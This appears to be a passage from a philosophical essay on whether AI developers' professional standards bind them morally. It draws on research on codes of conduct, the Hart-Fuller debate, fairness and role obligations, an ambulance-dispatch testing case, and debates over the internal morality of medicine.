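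Reminding people of their profession can also make them behave worse. Discover's *Bankers' bad behavior is driven by workplace culture* describes an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Half first answered questions about everyday habits such as watching television, and half answered questions about their work. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal report that everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and could earn $20 for each winning toss they claimed. The group asked about everyday habits reported wins on about 52% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting, while the group asked about work reported 58%.

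Zoe Rahwan and her colleagues did not find the same effect when they repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, so it does not hold for bankers in general. If the original result is sound for the bank studied, it shows that a professional identity strengthens whatever norms people associate with the profession. An appeal to "what good developers do" will help only where developers already associate good work with restraint.

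The wording of a promise matters as well. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) describes a study, led by Janis Zickfeld, that tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 British and American participants playing a game in which they could cheat on a tax for money. Ten of the oaths significantly improved honesty, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no significant effect. These participants made the promise immediately before they had a chance to break it, whereas a developer who signs a code on joining a company may not face a hard choice for years.

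### Codes with and without support

Companies have written codes of conduct for longer than software engineers have, and have studied them more. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, a third found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that codes could do harm.

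These figures shouldn't be read as votes, because the studies measured different things. In 61% of them, researchers asked people how they perceived practice, which tends to produce flattering answers. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective records. The most elaborate compared 485 American manufacturers and found that codes had a slight but insignificant effect on how often regulators took action against the companies. Even that comparison could mislead, since a company in legal trouble has more reason to adopt a code.

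Some studies in the review show what helps codes work. In an exercise with students, a code made a difference only if it came with sanctions. A survey by the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, found that employees thought worse of conduct at work when their company had only a code, but better of it when the company also had ethics training and an ethics office. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to go along with a boss who wanted to hide a calculation error. A code that promised amnesty for reporting the error changed the proportion who went along by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that this shows the strength of the boss's influence and does not prove that codes are useless.

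Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, then examined how the amount of unethical behaviour at work varied with whether a company had a code, what the code contained, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers backed it. Together these factors accounted for 30.4% of the variation, but having a code accounted for very little. The published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), gives the figure as 32% and adds that codes can even be counterproductive. The study is correlational, so the causes may partly run the other way, since managers at an honest company may find it easier to support its code.

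Training alone is not reliable, either. Weitzel and Kirchler mention an earlier study in which researchers put Dutch bank advisers through an ethics programme and then sent in auditors with a similar loan request. The programme had no measurable effect on the advice.

Most of this research concerns codes that a company writes for its own staff. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, one of the few studies to compare these with professional codes, used a sample of 613 American management accountants. Those whose employers had a code perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more likely to report it. Professional codes were not associated with either perceived wrongdoing or reporting. This is discouraging for software engineers, because the ACM's and IEEE's codes are professional codes, and the two associations have little power to discipline anyone.

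The supports that seem to matter most, such as managers' backing and real sanctions, usually come from an employer, an insurer or the state. Developers can supply some other supports themselves by reviewing one another's work, teaching newcomers about past disasters and refusing together to lower a limit they have set. Anaesthetists did much of this before their national society acted. But a developer whose manager wants to ignore a test result is in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers, and a code written by colleagues will protect that developer only if the manager has some reason to fear breaking it.

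## Why should a practice's standards bind anyone morally?

A developer may follow a standard because she fears her manager, an insurer or the law. But if Premise 3 is true, she ought to meet the standards of her work even when nobody would punish her for ignoring them, and ignoring them is a moral failure as well as poor workmanship. In the 1960s two legal philosophers, Lon Fuller of Harvard and H. L. A. Hart of Oxford, argued over a similar claim about lawmaking. Hart's objection applies just as well to AI.

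### Fuller, Hart and the art of poisoning

Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's laws and fails to make any law. Fuller draws eight principles from Rex's mistakes. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent and fairly stable. They should apply only to future conduct and require only what people can do, and officials should enforce them as written. Fuller calls these principles the "internal morality of law", meaning moral norms that follow from the nature of lawmaking. He argues that a ruler who punishes people under a secret or retroactive law shows indifference to their ability to direct their own lives.

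Hart replied in a 1965 review of the book that these were only principles of good craftsmanship. A carpenter follows the same principles whether he is making hospital beds or racks for torturers. Poisoning has principles too, such as avoiding substances that make the victim vomit and pills whose colour or shape might attract notice, but nobody would call them the morality of poisoning. Hart thought Fuller had confused doing something efficiently with judging whether it is worth doing.

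His objection fits the system that picks dissidents out of a crowd, since better testing would only make it more useful to the police.

In *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin* (1965), Fuller argued that because citizens generally defer to the law, officials are always tempted to exercise arbitrary power while appearing to apply rules. His example came from a study of an American federal agency, where a washroom order allowed each person one paper towel. Everyone, including senior staff, ignored it. But when an agent who had quarrelled with his superiors took a second towel in front of an official, he received a reprimand for breaking the rule.

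This example answers Hart better than it first appears to. The towel rule was a very efficient way to control staff because nobody normally enforced it, and the official who used it this way acted unfairly. So what makes rules effective for the people in charge can differ from what makes them fair to everyone else. AI companies face a similar temptation. A company earns trust by publishing safety tests, and it can exploit that trust by calling a system "tested" when the tests had little chance of finding a problem.

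The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that Fuller's special morality of law was unnecessary, because someone who uses a retroactive statute to have a man killed commits a wrongful killing, just as if he had used an axe. Fuller replied that breaking a promise is wrong in politics for the same reason as anywhere else, but only someone who understands politics can tell whether a candidate has made a promise or a confident prediction. He described the morality of politics as "a special application" of general moral principles.

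That reply helps AI developers, because people who know the field understand what a company commits itself to when it claims that a system has "passed its safety evaluation." The standards of the practice therefore help determine whether the company has misled anyone. But misleading people is wrong because of common morality, the basic moral rules that apply to everyone whatever their work. If the standards of a practice only apply these rules, premise 3 is fairly easy to defend, but the ambitious reading of premise 4 becomes hard to defend.

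Fuller also argued that honest procedure makes moral judgement possible, because nobody can properly assess whether a government's laws are just unless the government acts by known rules. Likewise, a published failure rate lets people outside the company judge whether a system is acceptable.

Fuller's account of where moral obligation comes from is harder to apply to AI development. He took it from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had studied Swiss children playing marbles. With no adult in charge, the children made the rules, interpreted them and had to obey them, and Piaget thought that their moral sense developed through this mutual dependence. Fuller saw lawgivers and citizens as having responsibilities to each other in much the same way. Developers who review one another's code resemble the children, but someone harmed by a system that a hospital bought had no part in making or interpreting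 the standards that the system's developers followed. Fuller's account therefore supports duties to colleagues, and to customers who rely on what a company tells them, better than it supports duties to strangers.

Hart may have conceded more to Fuller than people usually suppose. Bennett (2013), in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*, argues that Hart objected to calling Fuller's eight principles a morality but did not deny that following them has moral value. Hart wrote that general laws help people to predict the future and so contribute to their liberty and happiness. Bennett admits that this reading is unorthodox, and Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, concludes that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer. But even on Bennett's reading, Hart traces the principles' moral value to liberty and happiness, which are values from outside lawmaking. He also thought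 that a legal system could follow all the principles and still be deeply unjust.

A well-run practice can make new wrongs possible. Leslie Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, argues that law is by its nature "morally fallible and morally risky", with internal vices, such as legalism, as well as internal virtues. An engineering team can develop a similar vice if it treats a completed checklist as proof that a system is safe. Skilled people can also do harm on a larger scale than incompetent people could.

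### MacIntyre on evil practices

MacIntyre anticipated an objection like Hart's. In *After Virtue* he allows that some practices, in his sense of the word, may simply be evil. He doubts that any are and denies that torture qualifies as a practice, but does not want his argument to depend on either point. He also accepts that good practices sometimes lead to evil, as when a painter becomes so absorbed in his work that he neglects his family, and that courage sometimes helps people carry out an injustice.

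MacIntyre offers several ways to correct a practice. People can criticise it by appealing to the virtues, including those they learned in it. Someone who learns justice by giving colleagues fair credit can recognise when those colleagues treat outsiders unjustly. Sinnicks explains that, for MacIntyre, people who have properly acquired a virtue show it beyond the activity in which they learned it. MacIntyre adds that any morality of virtues also needs a moral law, which practices must obey. Finally, people have to find a place for each practice in a whole human life, so a painter must ask how much his painting matters compared with his children.

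All of this goes beyond the standards of the painter's or engineer's work. That is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers' norms to rest on their practice alone, though not for MacIntyre, because practices are only the first stage of his account.

His account also raises the question of who can make the criticism. Sinnicks describes practices as cognitively closed, which means that people without experience of an activity do not know enough to judge whether someone has done it well. This limit cannot apply to every kind of judgement, since people who have never poisoned anyone can still criticise poisoning, and a neighbour who knows nothing about art can see that the painter's children are hungry. Similarly, the public may be entitled to object to what an AI system is for even if they cannot judge whether a team designed its safety tests well.

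So MacIntyre does not claim that a standard binds people morally just because it belongs to a practice. Defenders of premise 3 need a further argument, and have looked for one in the nature of engineering, fairness between engineers, and the duties that come with a job.

### Engineers and shmengineers

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives the example of a house in *Self-Constitution* (2009). A house is a shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house. A builder who asks why the roof should keep out water has lost track of what he is building. Standards like this are constitutive, meaning that they are part of what it is to be that kind of thing or to take part in that activity.

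Applied to engineering, the argument starts from the claims that engineers make things that work under the conditions in which people will use them, and that nobody can do this without finding out how those things fail. Someone who takes up engineering has therefore accepted a standard that requires her to look for failures, and if she ignores them she is failing at something she set out to do. She can see this without a theory of value.

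Korsgaard also describes the limits of such standards. Nothing about houses explains why a builder should not block his neighbours' view of a lake, since a selfish builder can do so and still build an excellent house. Likewise, an engineer can ignore strangers' interests and still do excellent engineering, unless the definition of engineering already includes concern for the public. Someone could define it that way, but a critic would then ask why anyone should accept the definition.

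David Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006) raises a more general objection to philosophers, such as Korsgaard, who hope to derive moral norms from what it is to be an agent, someone who acts for reasons. Even if every agent must have certain aims, Enoch asks, why should anyone care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without those aims? A player who moves a chess piece illegally is not playing chess, but that gives nobody a reason to play chess. Unless we have a reason to be agents, he argues, learning what agents must do does not tell us what we ought to do.

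The objection is even easier to make about professions. Imagine a "shmengineer" who writes and sells software but makes no effort to learn how it fails. If someone points out that this is not engineering, the shmengineer can agree and carry on. Software companies don't need an invented word, because they already call unfinished products prototypes, previews or betas, and sometimes sell them.

One reply from defenders of the constitutive approach is that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks whether they have a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even if this is right, the same argument does not work for engineering, because many people quit engineering or never take it up.

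*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* develops the other reply, that the nature of agency can give agents genuine reasons to act even if they have no further reason to be agents. This reply works better for professions. A chess player has a reason to protect her king without first proving that chess is worthwhile, and an engineer likewise has an engineer's reasons for as long as she works as one. But the chess player's reason is not a moral one, and it disappears when she stops playing. The argument needs something more to show that careless engineering is morally wrong as well as bad engineering. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because they misunderstood where the authority of agency's own norm comes from. That kind of defence might support the norm of agency without supporting the norms of a trade.

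The shmengineer's position is weaker in practice than in theory, because customers usually pay for engineering. Someone who sells shmengineering under the name of engineering deceives them. But a shmengineer who labels everything honestly avoids this wrong.

### Davis on fairness

Michael Davis (1991) argues in *Thinking Like an Engineer* that engineers owe it to one another to follow their code. For Davis, as Byrne (2000) explains in a review of his later book, practitioners form a profession by setting limits on their own work through a code of ethics. Without a code, an engineer who refuses to cut corners may lose her job to one who is willing, and she can't solve that problem alone. If the code leads nearly all engineers to refuse, her employer gains little by replacing her, and she can do careful work without being penalized.

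Davis's argument has four steps:

1. Engineers cooperate under a code, and most of them follow it.
2. Everyone who practises as an engineer benefits, because the others' restraint makes it easier to resist pressure from employers and makes engineers' word more credible.
3. A person who voluntarily takes the benefits of other people's cooperation owes them a fair share of the same restraint.
4. So anyone who claims to be an engineer ought to follow the code, as long as it does not require anything immoral.

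Because of the condition in the last step, Hart's poisoners would owe one another nothing under a code for murder. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), Hart had defended a principle very like step 3. On Davis's reading, the Thiokol vice-president who took off his engineering hat before the Challenger launch was in the room to give an engineer's judgement. He could not use the standing that engineers had earned together by following their standards and then set those standards aside.

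Robert Nozick attacked the fairness principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns to entertain the whole street, each for one day a year. You have enjoyed listening, but you did not ask for it. Nozick thinks you do not have to give up your day when your turn comes, because people cannot put others in their debt just by doing things that benefit them. Davis has a good reply, since he means only benefits that people take voluntarily. People choose to become engineers, and anyone who does not want to follow the code can stop claiming the title.

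This reply makes AI developers a difficult case, because most of them claim no such title in any meaningful sense. They need no licence, and Griffin's interviews suggest that few rely on a code of ethics. Many call themselves engineers, but Davis's first two steps describe a working scheme of cooperation, and it is doubtful that AI developers have one. An engineer quoted at the start of *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992) complained in 1922 that the public did not regard engineers as professionals because they had no binding rules like those of doctors and lawyers. The federal court in New Jersey reasoned similarly about computing specialists in 1992. If a professional code earns AI developers little trust, they receive few benefits that would oblige them to follow it.

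Some AI developers do take part in smaller cooperative schemes. Researchers rely on each other to report results honestly, including failures, and someone who learns from other teams' published failures while hiding her own takes an unfair advantage. The employees of Google and OpenAI who signed the joint letter on military work in 2026 relied on one another in a similar way, and a signatory who then quietly volunteered for the work would have wronged the others. Neither scheme binds developers who never joined it, and neither is mainly about protecting the public from unsafe systems.

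Even where Davis's argument works, it seems to identify the wrong victim. When a bridge collapses because an engineer ignored the code, she has wronged the people on the bridge far more seriously than her fellow engineers. Davis can answer that the code puts the public first, so an engineer who treats her colleagues fairly by following it also protects the public. That is true of the current code, but if engineers voted to remove that clause, the duty of fairness would no longer protect the people on the bridge. Building the bridge badly would still be wrong, so another duty must already have applied.

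Davis gives engineers a moral reason to follow their standards, as stated in premise 3. But fairness is also a general moral principle, so the reason's authority comes from outside engineering.

### The executioner of Paris

Many people explain their duties at work by pointing to their role. A judge must apply a law she dislikes, and a nurse must care for a patient he can't stand. In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement whose content depends on the role's function in an institution and whose force comes from the role. An AI developer has a role in this sense. If part of that role's function is to keep dangerous systems from reaching the public, she ought to do that because it is her job.

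Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher at Harvard, tested this kind of reasoning with a real example in *Professional Detachment: The Executioner of Paris* (1995). Charles-Henri Sanson came from a family of executioners, served under the old monarchy and kept his post after the Revolution. He guillotined Louis XVI in January 1793 and, over the next year and a half, Danton and Robespierre, who had both voted for the king's death. He took his work seriously. Before France adopted the guillotine, he had warned the authorities in writing that beheading by sword depended on a sharp blade, a skilled executioner and a prisoner able to keep still.

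Applbaum gives the executioner Sanson a defence that modern professionals, especially lawyers, often use. Sanson argues that courts and governments decided who should die, and that an executioner who spared or killed people according to his own opinions would be more dangerous than one who simply did his job. He adds that society needs someone to fill the role, and that someone worse might replace him. Many people find this persuasive when a lawyer says it about a guilty client, but it sounds much worse from a man who kept working through the Terror.

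Applbaum criticizes the step from what a role requires to what the person in it may do. Even if the people who run executions determine what an executioner's rules are, that is only a fact about executions. Sanson's victims had reasons not to be killed, and those reasons were no weaker because he acted as an official. Nor could he change what he was doing by describing it as carrying out a sentence. Applbaum reprinted the essay in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), which also has a chapter called "Doctor, Schmoctor", the same joke that Enoch's title made seven years later.

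In *Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999), MacIntyre describes a railway official, J, whose superiors had trained him to keep the trains on schedule and take no interest in their cargo. In wartime the trains carried munitions, and later Jews on their way to extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know, and that it was not his responsibility to know. MacIntyre argues that people remain responsible for the limits they accept on what they need to know, and that to question those limits they need a sense of themselves that does not depend on their roles.

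AI developers risk J's kind of ignorance. *Excuses, excuses* argues that the market has created workplaces in which developers can be "unthinking" about their own roles while they build "thinking machines". An engineer who improves a general-purpose model may have little idea who will use it or for what. But her company keeps records of how customers use its products, so she can often find out more than J could, and not looking at them is partly her own choice.

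Hardimon would answer that roles create moral obligations only in institutions that people can accept on reflection. This condition separates a decent court from a revolutionary tribunal. It also keeps what is reasonable in Sanson's defence, since a society with a fair legal system may well want officials who do not follow their private opinions. But people need a standard from outside the role to decide whether an institution is acceptable. Fuller gave similar advice. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* quotes him as writing in 1955 that anyone drafting a code must first analyse the functions the profession performs in society.

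### A release with the tests cut short

Suppose a developer works on a system that ranks emergency calls for ambulance dispatchers. Her team planned to test it on 3,000 independent simulated calls. After 300 calls, all ranked correctly, her manager stops the testing because a competitor is about to release a similar product. The manager tells her to approve the release with a note that testing found no failures.

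The note is true, but it doesn't show how little the team knows. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests support only the claim that the system fails on fewer than about 1% of calls. An ambulance service that takes 2,000 calls a day could therefore see up to 20 dangerous mistakes a day. If the team had run all 3,000 tests and they had come back clean, the limit would have been 0.1%, or two mistakes a day.

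The constitutive argument implies that, as an engineer, she ought to ask for the other 2,700 tests, or at least insist that the note state the number of tests and the 1% limit. If the manager agrees to add those figures and calls the release a pilot, the engineer has met the standards of honest measurement, but callers are in as much danger as before unless the ambulance service reads the note and decides to wait.

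If the engineer resigns, the constitutive argument gives her little further guidance. The standards of good engineering will apply to whatever she builds next, but finishing the tests is now part of other people's work. If she had already signed the release, she still did a bad piece of work, but the argument does not explain why she should now do something about it.

When an engineer is asked to sign off on a release that may be unsafe, her duties of fairness depend on which associations she has joined. An IEEE member has promised to hold the public's safety paramount and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it, so she has a reason to refuse to sign and to report the problem. She owes this partly to other members, whose refusals would achieve less if their employers could always find someone more willing. If she belongs to no such association, she probably owes something only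 to colleagues who have refused similar releases or whose honest test reports she relied on.

Davis's argument holds up better than the constitutive argument when an engineer resigns from her company. She owes the duty to other engineers, not the company, so it continues for as long as she practises. If she leaves engineering to teach history, she stops taking the benefits of the profession, and the duty ends or at least becomes much weaker.

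Her job description may leave release decisions to managers, in which case her duty is to warn them and then do as they say. Sanson could have defended himself in much the same way. Applbaum would reply that if she signs, she helps expose callers to a danger she understands, whoever made the decision. On Hardimon's account, she might still have a role obligation to refuse if dispatchers could reasonably expect the person who signs a release to have checked it. When she resigns, nearly all of these obligations end. The main exception is confidentiality, which gives her a reason to keep quiet.

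But the callers remain in danger. She knows that an ambulance service trusts the system more than the tests justify, and that someone may die as a result. This gives her a reason to warn the service that does not depend on her being an engineer or an employee. A cleaner who found and understood the test records would also have it. The engineer's reason is stronger because she helped to build the system and create the danger. Her training also matters, because it lets her see what 300 clean tests leave unknown and what the ambulance service probably took "no failures" to mean.

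If she warns the service, she could break her confidentiality agreement and be sued. Whether she should do it anyway depends on how likely the system is to cause deaths, and few people outside the company could judge that as well as she can.

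## Can medicine's ethics do without an outside theory of value?

The engineer warns the ambulance service because callers may die, and she would have that reason in any job. According to Premise 4, the norms of a practice need no outside support of this kind. Medicine is the best place to test this claim, because doctors and philosophers have argued about it there for more than 40 years. The philosopher John Ladd started the debate in 1983 by applying Fuller's idea of an internal morality to medicine. He had fairly modest rules in mind, such as those against unnecessary treatment. Later writers claimed much more, and Ng and Saad (2021) point out in *Re-Examining the idea of internal morality in medicine* that people now use the phrase for irreconcilable ideas.

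### Pellegrino's derivation

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, made the most ambitious claim, that doctors' duties follow from the meeting between a sick person and a healer. Symons (2019), in *Pellegrino, MacIntyre, and the internal morality of clinical medicine*, says Pellegrino was building on MacIntyre's idea of a practice. Pellegrino sets out the argument most fully in *The Moral Foundations of the Patient–Physician Relationship*, a chapter in a textbook for military doctors.

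Pellegrino starts from the fact that people fall ill. Illness frightens people and takes away some of their freedom, and they often cannot recover without knowledge that somebody else has. They therefore have to enter an unequal relationship and trust a stranger who could exploit them. Pellegrino thinks this experience is the same in every culture and period, and will be the same for a patient on a space station.

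When a doctor asks a patient how he can help, Pellegrino treats the question as a promise that the doctor has the necessary skill and will use it for her benefit, not for his own or anyone else's. He notes that "profession" comes from a Latin word for declaring something openly. The patient can end the relationship whenever she likes, but while she is ill the doctor may leave only after another doctor has taken over.

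The doctor has promised to heal, so healing is the purpose of clinical medicine. For Pellegrino, healing serves the patient's good on four levels. The lowest is her medical good, such as a working leg or relief from pain. The second is her own view of what makes her life go well, the third is her good as a human being, which includes dignity and the freedom to choose, and the highest is her spiritual good. A blood transfusion might save the life of a Jehovah's Witness, but Pellegrino denies that it would heal her, because it would violate her highest good.

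The duties follow from this end. Doctors must be competent because patients rely on their skill. They must respect a patient's choices because overriding them damages part of her good. They must also be honest about what they don't know and willing to give up some income or time for her sake. Pellegrino claims that duties derived this way are "not dependent upon preexisting ethical theory", which is very close to premise 4.

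But the derivation depends on more than the meeting between doctor and patient. A promise binds the doctor only if people ought to keep promises, and Pellegrino himself says that keeping them is a matter of justice, owed to everyone. We can learn from medicine what the doctor promised, much as Fuller thought we can learn from politics what a candidate promised, but medicine doesn't explain why breaking a promise is wrong.

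The four levels are harder to defend as internal to medicine. Nothing about a broken leg shows that people have a spiritual good or that it ranks above their health. Pellegrino (2005), in *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient*, bases the human good on natural law, the tradition associated with Aquinas in which people discover moral truths by reasoning about human nature. He also describes the end of medicine as a subsidiary part of that good. So his account includes a general theory of value, although he would deny bringing it in from outside, since he thinks every human activity already serves that larger good.

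### Miller and Brody's changing ends

Franklin Miller, a bioethicist, and Howard Brody, a physician and philosopher, agree with Pellegrino that medicine has moral norms of its own, but they deny that it has a timeless essence. They consider "healing" too narrow a goal for medicine, and their own list includes diagnosing, preventing and curing disease, lessening pain, and helping a patient "to die with dignity". The doctor's dedication to patients who need medical care unites these goals.

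In *The internal morality of medicine*, Brody and Miller add duties that limit how doctors may pursue medicine's goals. Doctors must practise competently, be honest about what medicine can do, avoid harm out of proportion to the expected benefit, and stay faithful to the individual patient's interests. Brody and Miller use the goals and duties together to separate clear violations of medical morality from borderline cases. Selling an operation the surgeon knows to be useless would be a clear violation, while cosmetic surgery on a healthy nose is harder to classify.

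Both the goals and the duties can change as the profession argues with the rest of society. In *A Method in Search of a Purpose* (2001), John Arras, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, gives the example of the duty to treat contagious patients. When plague struck a city in earlier centuries, doctors such as Thomas Sydenham often left for the countryside with their rich patients. Today doctors largely accept that they must treat everyone. Arras thinks they accept this partly because the public has come to see health care as a basic need, like fire protection, and partly because the law gives licensed doctors a monopoly on providing it.

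Miller and Brody also disagree with Pellegrino about money. They can accept careful use of society's medical resources as a new duty for doctors. Pellegrino thinks that if care must be rationed, society should decide openly which treatments to provide, and that a doctor who secretly withholds care at the bedside has betrayed the patient.

### A request for a lethal prescription

Suppose a woman is dying of cancer, and her doctors have tried everything they know to control her pain. She asks one of them for a lethal dose of medicine that she can take herself.

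Pellegrino would allow a doctor to stop a cancer patient's chemotherapy and let her die of the disease, because he recognises no obligation to continue a treatment that is futile or too burdensome. The doctor can still heal her, in Pellegrino's sense, by comforting her, since "care is never futile". But he thinks that helping her to kill herself contradicts the purpose of medicine.

Miller and Brody allow assisted death in some cases. Relieving suffering is also one of medicine's goals, and they argue that it can outweigh the ancient rule against killing when nothing else works. They rest their case on what doctors are for, as Pellegrino does, and do not appeal to a right to die.

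Arras thinks this disagreement reveals a basic weakness. The rule against killing and the duty to relieve suffering both plausibly belong to medicine, and nothing in medicine ranks one above the other. Someone who wants to settle the question has to look outside medicine, for example to the patient's right to decide about her own life.

Pellegrino might reply that his four levels provide the missing ranking, but that ranking could support the woman's request if she sincerely believes that a chosen death would be the best end to her life. Her own view of her good favours the prescription, her good as a human being includes respect for her choices, and Pellegrino accepts that doctors must take into account a humanist patient's own spiritual good. To rule out her request, he has to add that deliberate killing always violates the human good. Many people believe this, but doctors don't learn it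 from treating illness.

Miller and Brody have a similar problem. If relieving unbearable suffering is enough to justify a lethal dose, it would also seem to justify giving one to a patient in the same pain who never asked to die. They could say that killing someone who wants to live does her disproportionate harm, but some patients can no longer express a wish. Requiring a request is the obvious safeguard, but Miller and Brody place respect for patients' autonomy outside medicine's internal morality, as Nir Ben-Moshe (2019) points out in *The Internal Morality of Medicine*. So both sides need a value from outside medicine at the point where they disagree.

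Arras also asks why, after centuries of obeying the rule against killing, doctors should suddenly find that their own values allow exceptions. He suspects that patients' rights movements and the declining authority of doctors changed their minds. But outsiders can draw a profession's attention to a goal it already had and was neglecting, without making that goal external. The patient's request is better evidence than the timing that the new weighting depends on outside values, which is what Arras needs to show.

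Whether medicine has a purpose that could rule out any practice is also disputed. The philosopher Christopher Boorse argues that doctors have always done things other than heal, such as providing contraception and sterilisation, so objections to euthanasia have to come from outside medicine. *Pathocentric health care and a minimal internal morality of medicine* replies that these practices are compatible with medicine being essentially about fighting disease. That may well be right, since a restaurant that also sells umbrellas is still a restaurant. But if doctors can do other things and still be doctors, it takes a further argument to show that they must not perform euthanasia.

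### What strong and weak versions leave out

Arras objects to strong versions of internal morality, including Pellegrino's, because they leave out values from outside medicine. His best example is informed consent, the rule that doctors must explain a treatment and obtain the patient's agreement. In the early 1970s American doctors complained that lawyers and liberal political philosophers had imposed this rule on them. Arras thinks they were right about where it came from, but hardly anyone now wants to give it up.

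Medicine may supply a duty without supplying its limits. Confidentiality is a good candidate for an internal norm, because patients who don't trust doctors to keep secrets will hide their symptoms or stay away. Arras calls this a "practical precondition" of medicine and compares it with Fuller's principles of lawmaking. But if a patient tells his psychiatrist that he is going to kill his former girlfriend, a psychiatrist who thinks only about preserving patients' trust has a reason to stay silent. The reason to warn the woman is that her life matters, even though she is not the psychiatrist's patient.

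Arras most strongly criticizes the view that medical morality is simply what doctors have agreed on. In one of his cases, a doctor insists on giving heart-attack patients the best clot-dissolving drug even if it works only a fraction of a percentage point better and costs about $2,000 more per patient. If the improvement were half a percentage point, doctors would have to give the drug to 200 patients, at an extra cost of $400,000, to prevent one additional heart attack. The doctor may be serving his patient faithfully, but other people pay for the drug, and some of them might need that money for their own treatment.

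Arras argues that because doctors' decisions affect outsiders, outsiders can always ask whether what physicians have agreed on is right. A profession has to answer that question when it makes its rules, unlike a club making rules for its own members.

Weaker versions such as Miller and Brody's avoid these problems because they let in self-determination, justice and the law. Arras replies that they do so only by giving up what made them internal, and that if doctors' idea of their duties already results from centuries of exchange with courts, patients and governments, nobody can say which part of it belongs to medicine. The first half of this objection is more convincing than the second, because Miller and Brody can point to goals such as diagnosis that nobody outside medicine pursues in the same way. But they concede that these goals cannot settle moral problems without help, which is enough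 to defeat the ambitious reading of premise 4.

Arras gives internal morality a smaller role. He thinks it can teach new doctors to see themselves as professionals rather than tradespeople and give them a basic education in virtues such as courage and truthfulness, but that it cannot determine what they should do about assisted death.

### Veatch and Beauchamp

The bioethicist Robert Veatch denies that an internal morality of medicine is possible. He imagines a society that relies on its surgeons to castrate singers so that they can fill an important religious role. Whether a surgeon should take part depends on one's views on the religion, mutilation and the singers' consent, and a better understanding of surgery won't do much to settle the question.

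Veatch adds that medicine contains many roles with different ends, and that even a single doctor may pursue several. A cancer specialist wants to prolong life and relieve suffering, and often cannot do both. To choose between them, the specialist needs some idea of what makes a life worth living. Veatch concludes that the ends of medicine come from the ends of human life, on which doctors have no special authority, and that patients and other citizens are entitled to help decide what medicine is for.

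Pellegrino gives a partial answer by limiting his claim to clinical medicine and giving research, prevention and public health their own ends. This removes some of the conflicts but not the cancer specialist's, which arise in clinical care.

Tom Beauchamp, co-author of one of the most widely used bioethics textbooks, accepts that professions have their own standards but holds that these need testing against common morality. The change in doctors' views on telling patients they have cancer shows why. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell them. In a similar survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. If the profession's agreement were the final test, concealment would have been right in 1961. On Beauchamp's view it was already doubtful, because the general rule against deceiving people also applied to doctors.

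Pellegrino distrusts this test because he thinks common morality is itself a social construction that could change. He also doesn't think agreement among doctors settles anything. He says the final test of a medical code is whether it contains moral truths that someone can argue for, whoever wrote it. This view is closer to Beauchamp's than their labels suggest.

### Rhodes on the trusted doctor

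Rosamond Rhodes, an American bioethicist, made a new case for medicine's independence in 2019 and developed it in her book *The Trusted Doctor* (2020). She argues that medical ethics cannot be common morality applied to patients, because the two often require different things. A nurse on a busy ward may not read the newspaper while people feel unwell, though a stranger in a café may. Doctors may not gossip about their patients or sleep with them, though friends may gossip and consenting adults may sleep together. A doctor ought to bring up a patient's smoking, which most other people politely ignore.

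Rhodes explains the difference with a thought experiment. An early society wants help with injury and disease, so it lets one group do things it forbids everyone else to do, such as cutting people open, giving them poisons and confining the infectious. These powers are dangerous, so society needs some assurance that the group will use them well. From this Rhodes derives a basic duty to seek and deserve trust, and a further duty to use medical powers for the benefit of patients and society. She lists 16 duties in all, and thinks doctors should write and revise the list because only they understand the work well enough.

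The examples show that doctors have special duties, but Beauchamp can accept that. The rules for an ambulance driver differ from those for other motorists, and the same concern for people's lives explains both. Rhodes's account also seems to rely on reasons that are not specific to medicine and that non-doctors can understand. Society demands assurances because doctors' powers can hurt people, and doctors should be trustworthy because patients are vulnerable.

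The journal that published Rhodes's paper also published several replies. In one, *Roles, professions and ethics*, Holm (2019) has considerable sympathy with her claim that medical ethics does not derive from common morality, but he is very sceptical about leaving its content to the profession. He questions whether medicine is a single profession. University-educated physicians and apprenticed surgeons used to belong to strictly separate professions, and he wonders whether American, Indian and Papuan medicine are the same profession today.

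The claim about expertise has a more serious weakness, which is that treatment decisions also depend on things patients know better than doctors. In the early years of the women's liberation movement, American surgeons routinely treated breast cancer with a disfiguring operation that removed the chest muscles along with the breast. Arras quotes a leading surgeon of the time who dismissed milder operations by saying, "Lesser surgery is done by lesser surgeons." He knew far more about tumours than his patients did, but a woman deciding how much of her body to give up for a better chance of survival also needed to know what the loss would mean to her, and she was the expert on that. Doctors' knowledge gives them a strong claim to be heard on risk and technique but does not make them the only people entitled to decide.

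### Ben-Moshe's middle position

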